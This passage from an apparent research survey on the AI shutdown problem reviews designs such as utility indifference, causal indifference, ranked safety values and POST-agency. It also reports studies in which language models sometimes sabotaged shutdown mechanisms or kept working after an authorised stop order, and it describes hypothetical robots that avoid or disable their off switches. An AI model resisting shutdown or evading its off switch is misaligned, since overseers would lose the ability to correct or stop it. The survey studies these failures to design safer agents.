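Bradley and Steele would blame maximin, rather than sets of probabilities, when an agent avoids free evidence. They favour a more permissive rule that allows any option the agent does not consider worse than another. They prove that this rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes permits the agent to do so. That may be good enough for a theory of rational choice, but it gives people little protection in the off-switch problem, where the rule would permit the robot to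 ask them but not require it to.

### What experiments have measured

A limited search found no experiment that tests whether an agent using maximin, minimax regret or an ensemble of reward models lets humans switch it off, though one may exist. The main studies of reward-model ensembles measured the quality of answers instead.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) is the closest work found. It trained small neural networks to reach a goal square in a grid world. At each step, the agent chose a direction and whether to accept shutdown. The experiment compared ways of rewarding shutdown, including small and large bonuses, so it tested a different remedy from combining several uncertain reward functions.

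Benavoli and colleagues describe shutdown tests in which Schlatter and colleagues gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish their work. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes priority, than when it was in the user's message. The tests show that resistance can occur in practice, but they did not vary how developers combined reward models in training, so they cannot show whether an ensemble would reduce it.

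Researchers could start with the obedience simulations by Milli and colleagues, replace the single robot with several that each lack some of the features people care about, and let the group override an order only if every member agrees. If the calculations above are right, the group should obey more often than a single robot when its members lack different features, but no more often when they all lack the same one.

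## Can acceptance of shutdown be made independent of the value model?

None of the methods so far makes a robot stop if what it is doing scores well under every reward function it considers. Carey proposed that shutdown should depend on one small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that checks for a shutdown command and overrides the rest of the system. The robot should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore this module, and a small incentive to keep it, even if its prior, reward function and list of actions contain serious errors.

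Later designs separate obedience from learned values in several ways. They tolerate much larger errors in the robot's goal, but each works only if some other component is correct, and in some designs that component itself depends on what people value.

### Patches for the sign-error game

Carey tried several patches on the sign-error game, in which the robot has a faulty formula in 10% of cases and the person would do better not to use the robot. The simplest patch hard-codes the robot to shut down whenever it receives the shutdown command. The person orders the safe alternative and then a shutdown. A working robot follows the first order, for a payoff of 1. A faulty one ignores that order but then has to shut down, for a payoff of 0. The person's expected payoff is now 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, although the faulty robot is as wrong about its goal as before.

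This patch fails if the robot can get the same result by a route that avoids the button. The faulty robot knows that it will obey any shutdown command it receives, and that people sometimes give commands by mistake, so it takes that route. Designers could add a large reward for shutting down, but then a working robot shuts down too, and the person gets nothing from either robot.

Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference is a subtler patch. When the robot is shut down, it receives as much utility as it would have expected from carrying on. In Carey's simple version, designers base this compensation on what the robot expects once it has reached the button. Suppose a faulty robot expects 54 units of utility from carrying on, so shutdown also gives it 54. If it would lose 0.1 by avoiding the button, it goes to the button and stops when told. If it would instead gain 0.1 by reusing the button's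 parts, it avoids the button.

| Patch | What the faulty robot does | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded obedience | Shuts down when told | 0.9 |
| The same, but the robot can avoid the button | Avoids it | Negative |
| Large reward for shutdown | Shuts down, as does a working robot | 0 |
| Utility indifference, avoiding the button costs a little | Shuts down when told | Positive |
| Utility indifference, avoiding the button gains a little | Avoids it | Negative |

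Raising the compensation to match what the robot would gain from the detour would make the robot exactly indifferent, and the theory would no longer predict what it does. Designers could let the person break ties, but because the robot would be indifferent wherever it could shut down, it would always defer and have no autonomy. Carey left this problem unresolved.

### Preparing for an order without influencing it

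Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, explain why utility indifference is so fragile. The agent plans its early actions as if no shutdown order will come, so it has no reason to look after equipment that it needs only for shutdown. Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed, has the agent prepare for both possible instructions. It maximises:

E[R | do(continue)] − k × P(still running | do(shut down))

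R is the task reward and k is a penalty. The "do" means the calculation sets the instruction from outside, so the agent gains nothing by making either instruction more likely.

Suppose a robot could gain 0.1 by selling the radio that receives its shutdown commands. Under utility indifference, it sells the radio. Under causal indifference with k = 100, selling adds 0.1 to the first term but subtracts 100 overall, so the robot keeps the radio. The same calculation would stop a faulty robot from taking the profitable detour in Carey's last game. But k has to exceed anything the robot thinks it could gain by staying on, so an error of 1,000 in the reward formula could still outweigh a penalty of 100.

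Causal indifference also gives the robot no reason to keep people informed. A robot that notices a fire starting in the next room will have prepared to obey an order to stop, but it might not mention the fire. Carey and Everitt prove that the method keeps people in control, but to do so they have to assume that such an agent will leave people well enough informed to give the right order.

### What human control requires

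Carey and Everitt turn these requirements into three conditions:

- **Obedience:** the agent, along with any sub-agents, shuts down whenever the person asks.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, carrying on has a lower expected value than stopping.
- **Caution:** shutting down has an expected value of at least zero, so the agent cannot make itself indispensable.

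Together these guarantee that using the agent does no harm on average. If carrying on looks worse than stopping, the vigilant person asks for shutdown and the agent stops. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, and the caution condition means that always shutting down has a value of zero or more.

Carey and Everitt's example is a chatbot that developers trained to keep people talking. It might manipulate a user's instructions, work out what the user really wants, and then do the opposite of what the user says. This chatbot shuts down exactly when it should, but it would fail a user who wanted it to obey. A good value model alone does not guarantee that an agent will do at least as well as shutdown when people's values and behaviour change. Carey and Everitt proved that an agent has this guarantee, for every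 change that leaves people vigilant, if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

Carey and Everitt then propose an agent that maximises any task reward subject to the three conditions. A wrong sign in that reward would affect only the agent's choice among policies that already keep the person in control. However, vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility function. As they acknowledge, designers who had that function could tell the agent to maximise it.

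They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits, or using attainable utility preservation as a stand-in for caution. These may require less knowledge of values than specifying a full reward function, but the theorem requires vigilance with probability one. Obedience doesn't depend on values at all, though designers still have to define shutdown for a system that has hired other agents or runs an electricity grid.

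### Ranking obedience above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate scores. From most to least weight, they are for deferring, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having little irreversible impact, and doing its task. In the one-step version, the agent scores +1 on deference for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.

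The weights are far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for disobedience. If task rewards lie between −B and B and have weight α₅, a different action can gain at most 2Bα₅ on the task. Giving up deference, which has weight α₁, loses 2α₁. Ignoring the middle three scores, the agent therefore waits whenever α₁ > Bα₅. Carey's sign error would make no difference, because the task reward stays between −B and B however wrong its formula is.

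Nayebi proved that the one-step agent always waits, whatever each side knows and however often the person errs. Because the agent asks before every action, the bypassing that Garber and colleagues found disappears, along with its benefits. The agent may also do harm if the person approves a bad plan. To show that people benefit, Nayebi has to assume vigilance and caution, as Carey and Everitt do.

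In practice, an agent would have to learn most of these scores. Nayebi proved that the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the error in the learned scores plus the error in planning. The theorem uses the largest error over all possible histories, although Nayebi describes it as a result about mean-squared error. A model can have a low average error and still give a very wrong score to the one history that matters, as in Cross and colleagues' railway example.

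The multi-step theorem is much weaker than the one-step result. It assumes that every safety margin exceeds 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by B. The margin for low impact is at most its own weight, α₄, while the sum is more than 4α₄ because the three weights above α₄ are larger. The assumption can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, so the discount factor γ must be below 1/9. An agent with such a discount factor hardly plans ahead, because it gives a reward one step away less than a ninth of the weight of an immediate one. The multi-step guarantee of benefit also requires every step without a violation to be worth B, the maximum for any step.

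Benavoli and colleagues give obedience strict priority over the task, instead of a large weight. The robot prefers stopping if told "shut down" and continuing if told "carry on". It compares its options on obedience first and considers the task only to break ties, so no finite error in the task reward can outweigh an order to stop.

Benavoli and colleagues also want people to be able to say that two options are incomparable. Someone who must choose between them may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and a robot that interprets this as poor judgement may become less willing to defer. Allowing incomparable options removes that source of error. But the robot still has to recognise an instruction and what counts as evading it, and they accept that a preference which changes with the instruction is hard to learn from data. Strict priority can also go too far, because a robot that ranks options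 by its chance of obeying would abandon a whole day's work to make its off switch one part in a billion more reliable.

### No preference about how long to run

Thornley (2025) argues in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that indifference is fragile because the agent's preferences are complete. If an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between a short run and a long one, any small improvement to the long run makes it prefer the long run, and it may then resist shutdown. Some ordinary preferences don't work like this. A person might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

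Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences between runs of the same length, but none between runs of different lengths. An agent counts as having no preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. Under some further conditions, these preferences imply that the agent ignores how likely each run length is and compares its options only within each length.

Suppose an agent wants only paperclips. If it leaves its off switch alone, it has an even chance of a short run with 10 paperclips or a long run with 100. Blocking the switch leaves it with one fewer paperclip in either case but raises the chance of a long run to 95%. An ordinary agent blocks the switch, because this raises its average from 55 paperclips to 94.5. Thornley's agent compares short runs only with short runs (10 paperclips against 9) and long runs only with long runs (100 against 99), so it leaves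 the switch alone even though its goal is completely wrong.

Thornley's agent would block the switch if doing so gained it one paperclip in either case. The design therefore protects people only where the agent would lose something by resisting, and the reusable button in Carey's last game remains a problem. The design also needs a working off switch and someone to press it, because an agent that is neutral about shutdown can still do harm while it runs.

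The main new requirement is that training produces this neutrality. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, reward an agent less each time it repeats a run length. The agent cannot observe its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose lengths at random. They trained two 8-billion-parameter language models this way, then tested them on new problems where delaying shutdown lowered the score for every run length. The average probability of delaying shutdown fell from 62% to 30% in one model and from 42% to 23% in the other.

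This is promising because the models were trained only on problems without uncertainty and then tested on problems with it, but the rate is still far from the near-zero level that a safety mechanism needs. In another test, one of the trained models favoured delaying shutdown when this improved its score for every length, as the theory predicts. The design also gives no guarantee about sub-agents, according to a comment published with the paper, although exact copies of a neutral agent would be neutral too.

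### Learning when to ask

*The Oversight Game* takes an existing agent, whose goals may be wrong, and adds a layer that learns when to ask for help. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, and a person simultaneously chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. The person can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the person has chosen to oversee. The layer has no model of what people want. The layer and the person receive the same reward, which includes a large penalty for any action on a list of unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing.

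In the paper's grid-world experiment, an agent had learned efficient routes before the researchers put lava across them. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. For a single decision, oversight that always prevents the accident is worthwhile if the chance of entering lava exceeds 0.4%, because asking and overseeing together carry a penalty of 0.2. After training, the agent reached its goal without entering lava, and each player intervened on about 28% of steps. The simulated overseer didn't know the way and picked safe moves at random. A second experiment used realistic office and household tasks, with language models playing both the agent and the human.

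The main theorem states that if acting without asking increases the agent's value, it cannot reduce the person's value. It assumes that the agent's and the person's incentives fit together in a particular way and that the person gains nothing from being asked in itself. If the two share a reward, the theorem is true by definition because they have the same value. If their rewards each differ from a shared one by up to κ, the person can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), which is 400κ when γ = 0.99.

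The layer can catch the original agent's mistakes however wrong that agent's goals are, provided the designers have listed the unsafe actions correctly. If they leave one out, taking it carries no penalty, and both players learn to avoid asking because asking reduces their reward. The players also learn by making mistakes, and about 15% of early runs in the lava world included a violation. That is acceptable in a simulation, but not if one mistake could be irreversible.

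### Is resistance likely enough to justify the cost?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for such designs needs stronger premises. A theorem of Thornley's shows that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to stop people from pressing its off switch if it prefers what happens when nobody presses it. Thorstad replies that a request can change that preference, as when a dog that would rather eat what it has found in the street drops it because its owner says so. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so an agent that cares about people would want to stop. Anyone who expects an agent to resist must explain why it would be badly confused about human preferences, or largely indifferent to them, even when people state them emphatically.

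In Carey's example, a faulty robot dismisses the shutdown order as a mistake, which shows how such confusion can arise. But Thorstad is right that constructed examples cannot show how common the problem will be. This is a good objection to confident predictions of catastrophe, but a weaker objection to building an independent off switch as a precaution.

Thorstad also objects that Thornley's design imposes a high "safety tax", or loss of performance. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run, or 100 if it presses a button to get a long run. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects 100. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5, and the loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness does not include this loss because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length. They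 acknowledge that counting total coins would be closer to the usual meaning of usefulness, but an agent that did well by that measure would prefer longer runs and might resist shutdown.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Thorstad yet. A defender of Thornley's design could answer that people can usually lengthen a run by not pressing the off switch. That answer would work for an office assistant, but not for a space probe that has to turn its solar panels towards the sun to keep running. Thorstad also suggests that clearer requests might remove much of the resistance that researchers have observed. However, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found in *ShutdownMod* that some current language-model agents occasionally kept working even after verifying that an authorised person had told them to stop.
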